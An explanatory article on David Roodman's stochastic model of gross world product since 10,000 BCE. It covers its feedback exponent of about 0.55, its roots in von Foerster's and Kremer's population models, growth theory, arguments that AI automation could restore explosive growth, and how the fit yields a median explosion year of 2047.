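# Roodman's stochastic model of world output and its feedback exponent

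## The growth equation, its history and the data

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. David Roodman, of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a statistical model of how GWP has grown since 10,000 BCE. Growth in the model is partly random, but the percentage growth rate tends to rise with output, roughly as output to the power 0.55 in Roodman's fit to the historical record. In the model's projections, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

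On 15 June 2020 Open Philanthropy published Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an article for general readers, together with data, code and a draft technical paper on which he invited comments. The technical paper, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), was not posted to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. It is still dated June 2020, and its data stop at 2019.

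Roodman wanted to know whether forecasters can learn anything about this century from ten thousand years of growth that they would miss by studying only the last two hundred. Recent growth in the richest economies looks steady, with output per person in the United States rising by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth is slowing, and even under the United Nations' high projection it falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. A forecaster who combines these facts will expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. This forecast is an inside view, which means it rests on the details of the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended checking such forecasts against an outside view, drawn from the statistics of past cases, and Roodman set out to supply one. His past cases include the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two accelerations that hardly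 anyone foresaw.

### The equation

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays fixed, as in an epidemic whose cases double every week. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises with size, so that doubling times shrink. World output has generally grown this way. In Roodman's series, the first doubling after 10,000 BCE took about 6,000 years, a doubling from the level of 1 CE took more than a thousand, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19, though the one that began in 1950 took only 15.

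The simplest equation with this property is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is output or population, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the feedback exponent. If B is zero, size drops out and growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is superexponential. At Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.552, a doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.47, and a tenfold rise multiplies it by about 3.6.

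The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so the equation also reads dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). The easiest way to solve it is to follow x = y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows. The chain rule gives dx/dt = −sB, which means that x falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line must reach zero, and when x is zero, y is infinite. In terms of y, starting from a value y₀ at time zero, the solution is

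y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

and the explosion comes at

t = y₀^(−B) / (sB).

A smaller starting output or a smaller s pushes the date back. Neither removes it.

Doubling times give the same result without calculus. Each doubling of y multiplies its growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. At B = 0.552 that factor is 0.68. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 68, the third 47 and the fourth 32. These durations form a geometric series whose sum is about 3.1 times the first term, so infinitely many doublings fit within 315 years. Weaker feedback makes the total longer but still finite. At B = 0.1 it is about 15 times the length of the first doubling. Under exponential growth the factor is exactly 1, so every doubling takes equally long and the total time is infinite.

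### Von Foerster and Kremer

The equation came into the study of human history through population. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Mora and Amiot started from biologists' usual model of a species in a confined space, in which crowding slows growth. They thought people might be different, because animals that cannot communicate compete with one another, while people can form coalitions. A larger coalition may be better at overcoming natural hazards, so that growth speeds up as numbers rise. Roodman points out that exponential growth requires no such interaction, since two separate populations that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% in total. A growth rate that depends on the size of the total population implies that people affect one another.

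Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve by least squares. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The fitted exponent, in the notation used here, was about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half the time left until population becomes infinite. The fitted date for infinite population was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs, for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that the choice of day was a joke.

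The day has now passed, with world population a little above 8 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The stated margin of error runs to 2032, but population is so far below the curve that the extra years hardly matter. For 2019, the formula gives more than 23 billion people, but the actual population was 7.6 billion.

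The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, and the formula correctly gives about 5.5 billion for that year. This match makes the formula look somewhat more accurate than it was. In the 1970s actual population ran a little over a tenth above the curve, and the growth rate, which should have kept rising under the formula, had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. The curve caught up with actual population around 1993 because it was still accelerating while the population no longer was.

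How much the 1960 authors believed in their date is debatable. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that they expected some social or biological control to intervene. They called for such a control, a "peoplo-stat" that would reduce the average family to a little over two children. Although no one set one up, fertility has since fallen most of the way to that level, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

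Von Foerster and colleagues had two thousand years of data, a close fit, and a projection that ran, by their own count, only 4% beyond the last observation. Their forecast still failed because people came to want fewer children. Roodman accepts that the failure should make forecasters humble, but he notes that total output has slowed less than population, partly because poorer countries have been catching up. He also thinks output measures the world's capacity to innovate better than population does. Both are reasons to try the equation again with GWP in place of population. Robin Hanson had in effect done this in 2000 with a different model, a succession of exponential growth modes.

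Before that, the economist Michael Kremer had given the population version a stronger theoretical basis. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves technology faster, because it has more potential inventors and any number of people can use the same idea. The second is that technology limits how many people the world can feed, so population soon rises when technology improves. Together they imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is an exponent of 1. As further evidence, Kremer found that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and faster population growth.

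Kremer's world population series went back a million years. He estimated how the average growth rate between consecutive observations varied with population at the start of each interval. Roodman reports that the exponent was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, using data through 1960, just before world fertility began to fall. He also cites a figure of 1.03 from another of Kremer's regressions. With an exponent of 1.22, each doubling takes 0.43 times as long as the last.

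Roodman found a fault in how Kremer's regression handles chance. Suppose population evolves in five-year steps, each with a growth rate set by the equation plus a random shock. If good harvests in the first step leave population 10% higher than it would have been, then at an exponent of 1.22 the equation gives a growth rate about 12% higher in the second step. The shock therefore affects later growth, and over a thousand years it may compound many times, so that population grows far larger in a few lucky histories than in the rest. Kremer's regression leaves out this compounding. It computes growth from the starting population and adds one independent error at the end, of the same form whether the interval is five years or five thousand. If that form is right for five-year intervals, it cannot also be right for ten-year intervals, because the error from the first five years would affect growth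 in the next five.

The error in Kremer's method makes its estimates less precise more than it biases them. Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories with a known exponent. Kremer's method overestimated the exponent by only 0.019 on average, but its estimates were between two and three times as scattered as those from Roodman's method. The artificial histories came from Roodman's model, which gave his method the advantage. Still, the test suggests that the error is not a reason to reject Kremer's central finding of positive feedback. The error matters more for estimating how likely an explosion is and when it would come, which Kremer was not trying to do.

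### The data

No one recorded world output for most of history, so Roodman estimates it by multiplying population by output per person. For population, he uses the 1978 atlas of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones up to 1400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures from 1500 to 2010, and United Nations figures after that. For output per person, he sets 10,000 BCE at $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and uses Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 CE and 1500 onwards, with some later revisions for Western Europe. He extends the series from 2010 to 2019 using growth rates from the International Monetary Fund.

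All values are in 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity, which means comparing incomes across countries at rates that keep purchasing power constant instead of at current exchange rates (DeLong 1998).

| Year | Population (millions) | GWP per person | GWP | Assigned uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 billion | ±100% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 billion | ±75% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 billion | about ±46% |
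| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 billion | ±25% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 billion | ±13% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36.8 trillion | ±1% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73.6 trillion | ±1% |

The uncertainties come from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. Its compilers give ranges for a handful of dates, and the rest (the figures for 1000 and 1820 in the table) are linearly interpolated. The compilers do not say how likely the true values are to fall within the ranges, and taken literally, a margin of 100% on the earliest figure would include a population of zero. Roodman uses the percentages only as a rough guide to how much weight to give each observation. An observation with uncertainty h, expressed as a fraction, has a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), so the one for 10,000 BCE counts a third as much as one from 2019.

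Roodman had no income figures for the years between benchmarks before 1500, so he assumed that the logarithm of income per person moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. This assumption is reasonable over long periods, in which both rose, but doubtful over short ones. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, however, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

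J. Bradford DeLong's earlier series fills the same gaps differently. He measured how income and population growth moved together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, and applied that relationship to antiquity. Roodman objects that people in those later years were escaping the limits that had kept their ancestors near subsistence, so the relationship may not apply to earlier periods. DeLong estimates that income rose from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years CE, whereas Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people there were.

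The published series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they borrow from one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his population figures before 1500, and that DeLong took his from Kremer. Kremer in turn relied on McEvedy and Jones from 10,000 BCE to 1900. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their own methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

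Before 1800, changes in Roodman's gross world product (GWP) series mostly reflect changes in population. From 10,000 BCE to 1700, population rises about 150-fold in his data, while income per person rises by a factor of 1.6 from an assumed starting value. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth in output over this period. Income per person has contributed more than population only since 1820, rising nearly 14-fold while population rose sevenfold. So for all but the last two centuries, the evidence that higher output speeds up output growth is mostly the evidence Kremer already had that a larger population speeds up population growth.

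## What growth theory says about output feeding its own growth

Von Foerster's curve fit the past closely but failed as a forecast. Roodman thinks his equation is more trustworthy than a fitted curve because it is a special case of the models economists already use to explain growth. The standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces accelerating growth if technology and population depend on output, as capital already does.

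### Why ideas speed up growth

Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has four inputs: labor, capital (factories and equipment), human capital (skills and education) and technology (know-how, not devices). The economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to raise every input to two units. Doubling the workers, factories and skills amounts to building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology then doubles what those workers and factories produce, to four units a year.

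The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling labor, capital and human capital triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, so output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. One generation later, each input has risen sevenfold, to 42, and output has reached 1,764.

Without better technology, the acceleration disappears. If technology stays at one unit while the other three inputs grow through reinvestment as before, output doubles every generation, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

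Technology makes this difference because any number of people can use the same idea, as Kremer also assumed. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same design as the first. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason, and Paul Romer based a theory of growth on this property in 1990. Doubling the machines and workers is enough to double output, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

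### The general model

In Roodman's general model, output is a product of powers of the inputs:

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

Here A is technology, K capital, P population (which also serves as the workforce), H human capital and R natural resources, which stay fixed at 1 for now. An exponent of 0.3 means that a 1% rise in that input raises output by about 0.3%. Every year, each input other than resources changes by

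s × A^φ × Y − d × (current amount of the input)

Reinvested output adds to the input at a rate that s controls, and depreciation removes a fraction d. The factor A^φ lets technology make reinvestment more or less productive. For technology itself, φ describes the returns to research. At zero, a given amount of research spending always adds the same amount to technology. Below zero, it adds less as technology advances. Roodman chose these values for illustration:

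| Input | Exponent | s | d (per year) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 0.025 | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 0.3 | 0.25 | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2% | −0.1 |
| Human capital | 0.3 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.1 |

The −0.5 for technology matches a value the economist Charles Jones used in a 2001 simulation of growth since 25,000 BCE. The small values for population and human capital represent parents having fewer children and investing more in educating each one as technology advances.

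Roodman ran the model from a Stone Age start, with population set to 1 and the other inputs all set to the same, much lower value. When that value is 0.03117, the economy stays almost static for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, the date he was aiming for. If it is 0.03107 instead, depreciation exceeds reinvestment and the economy decays.

This sensitivity reflects a general result. When every input depends on output, the economy has a level at which reinvestment exactly replaces depreciation, but this balance is unstable. A small push upward leads to accelerating growth, and a small push downward leads to decline. Growth at a constant positive rate is impossible unless the parameters happen to satisfy an exact equality.

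The returns to research mainly determine how robust the instability is. With the exponents in the table, the balance is unstable if 0.9 + 0.1φ > 0, where φ is the value for technology, which means φ must be above −9. The illustrative value of −0.5 and an estimate from recent history are both far above that. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that American research has been yielding less and less for the money, and Roodman calculates from their data for 1930 to 2015 that φ was about −3.

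The Solow-Swan model uses the same kind of production and reinvestment equations, but its growth settles to a constant rate because labor and technology are exogenous, meaning the economist sets their growth from outside the model, usually at a constant rate. Capital still grows through reinvestment, but each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so this feedback alone cannot sustain growth. In the long run, output grows only as fast as labor and technology allow, so constant growth is, as Roodman puts it, an assumption of the model.

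Solow made the assumption because it left the causes of technical progress to later research and matched the fairly steady growth of industrial countries over the previous century. But taken literally, it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, which is hard to believe over ten thousand years.

### What the fitted exponent implies about research

Roodman's statistical model contains only GWP, so it cannot measure the returns to research directly. He links the two by noting that as a model with several inputs nears an explosion, the inputs accelerate together and output behaves more and more like the single-variable equation. If labor, capital and human capital have constant returns, and technology does not on average change how well reinvestment in them works, then approximately

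φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

The fitted exponent of 0.552 gives a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This φ is close to zero, so over the long run a given amount of research spending seems to have added about the same amount to technology whenever people spent it.

In this model, growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find, as evidence suggests they are. This is because output, and with it research spending, may rise faster than the cost of improving technology. The cost of a 1% improvement is proportional to technology raised to the power 1 − φ, so each doubling of technology multiplies it by 16 if φ is −3, and by about 1.7 even if φ is 0.20. Roodman gives the example of computer chips. Further gains in speed are getting more expensive, but the world has never had more money to spend on them.

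If φ is −3, the formula implies a B of about 0.15. The formula is only rough this far from zero, and Roodman's exact solution for a model without depreciation gives 0.2. Both values are well below 0.552 but still positive, which is enough for an explosion.

### The break in the population link

So far the argument has assumed that population responds to output. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, objects in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that this stopped being true in developed countries around 1880. He accepts that the feedback Kremer described probably did much to speed up growth before then. After that, fertility fell while incomes rose, so extra output now makes people richer and better educated without increasing the population.

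Under Roodman's instability condition, if population grows at a constant rate that does not depend on output and everything else stays as in the table, the threshold for φ moves from −9 to about −1.6. At the American estimate of −3, the economy then no longer explodes but settles into steady growth at about twice the rate of population growth. At −0.5, or at the 0.20 that the long-run fit implies, it still explodes. The strength of Davidson's objection therefore depends on which estimate of the returns to research applies today. The American estimate seems the better guide because it comes from data on research in the modern economy, while the long-run figure comes from a period during most of which population did respond to output.

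Davidson considers the rival explanation that research became less productive in the twentieth century. In the models he examines, growth would have continued to accelerate despite the lower returns if population had kept responding to output. He concludes that the fall in fertility was probably the decisive change, though he thinks some uncertainty is reasonable.

To explain the steady growth since then, he favors semi-endogenous models, which Jones introduced in 1995. In these models research has diminishing returns, so a fixed number of researchers improves technology more and more slowly, and steady growth requires ever more researchers. Jones's 2001 model extends the idea to the distant past by making fertility depend on income. While people are poor, population and ideas reinforce each other, as in Kremer's theory, and growth accelerates for thousands of years. Once people are rich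 enough, fertility falls and growth becomes steady. Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model produces a similar pattern, with fertility falling when technology advances quickly.

Roodman finds population growth a sensible candidate for the source of steady growth, but says the American record does not fit it well. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in output per person did not slow to match. A defender of the semi-endogenous account can answer that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people. Davidson notes that research effort has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate. But the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, so Davidson expects growth to slow this century unless something makes up for slower population growth.

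Other explanations of steady growth also have problems. Most models that explain technological progress, rather than assuming it, produce a constant growth rate only if some parameter has an exact value, and there is no obvious reason why it should. A 2020 model by the economist Peretto avoids this problem. In it, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep entering the market and spread research spending more thinly, which holds growth steady. Davidson finds some of the model's implications implausible, including that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. The difficulty of explaining steady growth makes him, like Roodman, more inclined to think that the recent steadiness is temporary. However, this difficulty alone does not favor a return to acceleration over a slowdown.

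### AI in place of people

Davidson makes an exception for advanced AI. Extra output no longer brings more people, but it can pay for more computers. If AI could do any job more cheaply than a person can, more computers would amount to more workers. New ideas would raise output, output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Reinvestment would again increase the supply of labor, so growth would accelerate for the same reason as before 1880.

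This would require very wide automation of production, research and the adoption of new technology. In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and one essential task that no machine can do may hold back the whole economy. Davidson accepts that such bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth, which he defines as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. In 2021 he estimated a more than one in three chance that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth.

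*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions in more detail, using a semi-endogenous model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens the feedback from better technology, which speeds up further research, and from higher output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

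What AI automates also matters. In a literature review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, but automating research alone might not. Models of automated research tend to assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this assumption, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The author still thinks automated research would probably produce an explosion.

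Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback within AI research is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since AI coding agents came into use, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, and that figure has been rising.

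Even if AI progress passed this threshold, world output might not accelerate with it, because AI could get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The 2026 papers therefore support Davidson's exception as a conditional claim, and by their September estimate the condition was not yet met. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be, since Davidson, Korinek, Halperin and Trammell wrote much of this work in overlapping teams.

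### What infinity can mean

Growth can speed up forever while output stays finite at every date. This can happen in a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, where growth depends on the logarithms of population and technology instead of their powers. In Roodman's equation, output does reach infinity, which no real economy can do, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Roodman looks for the reason in what his models leave out.

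The equations leave out delays. They treat invention and reinvestment as continuous and assume that every improvement spreads around the world instantly, but real innovations take time to adopt. Ignoring this may do little harm when the economy grows by 1% a year, but it would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. Delays are enough to remove the infinity. In the example with four inputs, growth happens in steps of a generation, and output is finite after any number of steps. It still becomes enormous, so delays do not rule out a dramatic acceleration.

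The models also hold fixed the rules people use to divide output among consumption and the various kinds of investment. This simplification is reasonable for an economy near a steady state, but much less so for one that is changing radically, because people would see the change and adjust what they save and build.

Natural resources may impose the hardest limit, since all production depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior. In the model above, resources are fixed at 1, which slows growth but does not prevent an explosion. Roodman ran another simulation in which resources renew by 0.1% a year and production uses them up. At first resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output soars, production uses up resources far faster than they can recover. Because the model multiplies its inputs together to calculate output, output falls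 to zero when resources run out, however much capital and technology the economy has.

The simulation shows that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without predicting infinite output. It is less useful as a forecast of collapse, because people in it keep depleting resources by the same amount per unit of output until nothing is left. Roodman notes that a real society might avoid this, for example by switching to energy that does not harm the climate and using it to clean water and store carbon.

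## The fitted model: the exponent and the explosion dates

Growth theory allows positive feedback of almost any strength, so the size of B has to be estimated from data. Roodman put random shocks into the growth equation itself instead of fitting its smooth curve to the GWP series. He did this because plagues, wars and chance inventions also moved output, and each of them affected later growth.

### The random equation

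Without shocks, the equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

where Y is GWP in billions of dollars. The term with s is the feedback from output to growth, and δ is a constant percentage rate of growth or decline that does not depend on output. A negative δ represents depreciation. Mathematicians call this a Bernoulli equation, which means that it is nonlinear but becomes linear when a suitable power of Y replaces Y.

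The random version, which Roodman calls the superexponential diffusion, is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

A diffusion is a continuous-time process that combines a systematic drift with random shocks at every instant. The drift is the part in parentheses. The shocks dW average zero, and their variance over any period equals the period's length in years. The factor in front of dW, which sets the size of the shocks, is σ times the geometric mean of Y and Y^(1+B), the two powers of output in the drift.

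Dividing by Y gives an expected growth rate of sY^B + δ a year. The standard deviation of a year's growth is about σY^(B/2). Both rise with output when B is positive.

Each run of the equation produces a different history. Roodman's article for general readers plots twenty of them, all starting from the estimated output of 10,000 BCE. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and has not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

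### From output to a process known in finance

As in the equation without shocks, the easiest quantity to follow is X = Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output is infinite. The ordinary chain rule no longer works, because upward and downward shocks to Y do not cancel out in a curved function of Y. The calculus that Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century adds a correction for this, and the result is

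dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The last term in c is the correction.

William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and economists know it as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model of interest rates. The shocks shrink with the square root of X, so when X reaches zero they vanish and only c can move it. If c is negative, X cannot rise again, and the explosion in output is permanent.

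The equation does not make explosion inevitable, because X never reaches zero if σ²/2 is at least as large as s. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves output 1% lower, so large enough shocks cancel the feedback in a typical history. Roodman had hoped randomness would make infinite output possible without making it certain, but in his preferred fit s is about 14 times σ²/2, so the shocks are too small to cancel the feedback.

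The transformation's main benefit is an exact formula for the probability of any later value of GWP, given an earlier value and the time between them. Roodman applies it to each pair of consecutive observations and chooses the parameters that make the whole series most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Without the formula, he would have had to simulate many histories for every set of parameters he tried. The formula also handles uneven spacing between observations, which in his series ranges from nine to 5,000 years. Because the model assumes that the same process operates at every instant, it avoids the inconsistency he found in Kremer's regression.

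The drawback is that B controls the shocks as well as the drift. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, but he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. The preferred fit suggests that it does. It implies a standard deviation of annual growth of about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and about 10 points in 2019, yet annual growth in his data stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019.

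Roodman tested his procedure on 10,000 artificial histories, each starting at $1.6 billion and sampled at 36 dates spaced in proportion to those in the real series. His estimates of B had almost no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method, so the procedure recovers the exponent well if the equation is right.

### The preferred estimate

Roodman mildly prefers the sample that starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. This sample gives a B of 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. The median explosion year, starting from 2019 output, is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

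He also fitted a version with s set to zero, in which expected growth is the same percentage at every level of output. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much worse this version fits, is 61.7, far above the 3.84 needed to reject it at the 5% level. This is strong evidence against a single constant growth rate for the past twelve thousand years. It is much weaker evidence about whether growth became steady in the last century or two, because neither version allows for a change of regime.

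The estimated depreciation rate is only 0.003% a year, with a standard error almost four times as large, so the data are also consistent with no depreciation. Machines and skills wear out far faster, but Roodman suggests that such a low rate could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

The most extreme number in the results is a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes from its 2019 level. This probability would be zero if δ were zero, because only depreciation lets output avoid explosion forever in the fitted equation. The figure also depends on the equation being correct and continuing to apply indefinitely, and any reasonable doubt about that is far larger than 10^−69.

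### How the fit leads to 2047

The explosion date follows from a short formula. Over a few decades, depreciation changes the answer by only a few days, and without it the waiting time is

t = X₀ / (a × G)

where X₀ is the starting value of X and G is a random number from a gamma distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve over positive numbers. The shape of the distribution depends on the estimates of a and c. In the preferred fit its median is 23.45.

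GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion. Raising 73,640 to the power −0.5516 (the exponent before rounding) gives an X₀ of about 0.00207. The estimate of a is e^(−12.66), or about 0.00000318. Dividing X₀ by a gives 651, and dividing that by 23.45 gives 27.8 years. Adding 27.8 years to mid-2019 puts the median explosion date in 2047.

The same formula gives the spread of dates. G lies between 16.4 and 32.3 with 90% probability, which puts the wait between about 20 and 40 years and the explosion between roughly 2040 and 2059. This range reflects only the randomness of future shocks, with the parameters held at their estimated values.

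Roodman's article gives a 95% confidence range of ±16 years around the median explosion date of 2047. This range covers only the uncertainty about the median, which arises because 36 rough observations cannot determine the parameters exactly. Different parameters would move the whole distribution of dates earlier or later. A full forecast needs to include both this uncertainty and the randomness within the model, and Roodman combines them by drawing new parameters for each simulation run. The simulations still assume that the equation has the right form.

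The date at which growth becomes extraordinary is more useful than the date of infinite output. Davidson used the fitted model to find the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30%. The median is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The median is only four years before the median explosion date, because the last doublings take little time.

Starting the calculation in 10,000 BCE gives much less precise dates. The median explosion year is then 1527, and with the parameters held fixed, the middle 90% of dates run from about 2000 BCE to after 7000 CE. Knowing how large output had become by 2019 removes nearly all of this spread.

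The 2047 date is also early largely because the fitted equation has the economy growing at about 7% a year in 2019, when GWP actually grew by 2.9%. Without shocks, the time to explosion is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. The fitted growth rate gives 25 years, and the shocks add two or three more. With the actual growth rate and the same B, the time to explosion would be a little over 60 years, which puts the explosion in the early 2080s.

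### Other data and starting dates

Roodman repeated the fit with other samples and series. Standard errors are in parentheses where he reports them.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) |
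| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) |
| Preferred sample, early figures lowered | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Preferred sample, early figures raised | 0.616 | 2043 |
| Preferred sample, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| DeLong's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.558 (0.068) | 2175 (48) |
| GWP per person | 1.699 (0.335) | 2028 (5) |
| GDP per person in France | 0.945 (0.262) | 2065 (43) |

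B is well above zero in every row, so the finding of positive feedback does not depend on any one of these choices. The median explosion date is more sensitive to them, varying by 32 years across the four main GWP samples, which is the full width of the ±16-year range.

Using annual figures after 1950 lowers B by more than 0.1. Roodman attributes this to the equation's assumption that future growth depends only on current output, which may be wrong from one year to the next. If output moves in cycles around a trend, growth tends to be slow after a year above the trend and fast after a year below it. All the annual observations come from the period of highest output, so in the fit these reversals look like evidence that high output slows growth. Most of these cycles don't show up in observations a decade apart.

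The form of the shocks probably helps lower B in the annual fit, because B also determines how quickly the shocks grow with output, and annual growth has been fairly steady since 1950. In that fit, the implied standard deviation of growth in 2019 is a little under 5 percentage points, about half the figure in the preferred fit. Sampling by decade removes the distortion from cycles, but it also removes some of the evidence that the shock term is wrong.

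The longer samples add three very rough observations from before 10,000 BCE, based on the ecologist Edward Deevey's population estimates. Oddly, when these samples use annual data after 1950, the fitted model gives a 97.8% chance that a history starting from the output of a million years ago never explodes.

The cause is the same unstable balance between reinvestment and depreciation that appears in the growth models. In this fit the break-even level of output is $77 million a year, but the series starts at $50 million, so growth could begin only after a run of lucky shocks. When Roodman simulated 99 histories from that start, output took off in one of them within a quarter of a million years. The other samples start above their break-even levels:

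| GWP sample | Output at start | Break-even output | Chance of never exploding, from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual | $50 million | $77 million | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade | $50 million | $45 million | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade | $1.6 billion | $69 million | about 2 in 10 billion |

The 61% and 15% figures have standard errors of more than 50 percentage points, so they are almost uninformative. Roodman offers two interpretations of the 98%. Civilization may have been improbable, in which case people can wonder about it only because they live in one of the rare histories where it arose. Or the equation may be too simple for such a long period, and he thinks it is surely incomplete. Early populations probably stayed near a stable balance set by the food supply, which an equation with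 a single variable cannot reproduce. The equation also uses the same parameters before and after language developed, although language probably changed how fast ideas could spread. Starting from 2019 output, the same fit again makes explosion almost certain, with a median year of 2060.

**Errors in the early figures.** To see how much the guesses about ancient output matter, Roodman shifted every observation down or up in proportion to its uncertainty. This divides or multiplies the figure for 10,000 BCE by 2.7 and leaves recent figures almost unchanged. If the early figures are lower, more of the growth happened while output was small, so the acceleration looks weaker and B falls. The median explosion date moves by only three or four years in either direction. However, the check moves all the early figures the same way, so it does not test errors that would change the shape of the early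 record, such as overstating output in 1 CE while understating it in 1000 CE.

**Population and income per person.** For population, B is almost the same as for GWP but about half of Kremer's estimates. The median explosion date is as late as 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen. Roodman considers the equation less suitable for both population and GWP per person. It describes a quantity that people reinvest to produce more of it, which they do not do with GWP per person. The model also fits GWP per person poorly. Starting from 10,000 BCE, it puts the median explosion in 6822 BCE, so its forecast of 2028 deserves little weight.

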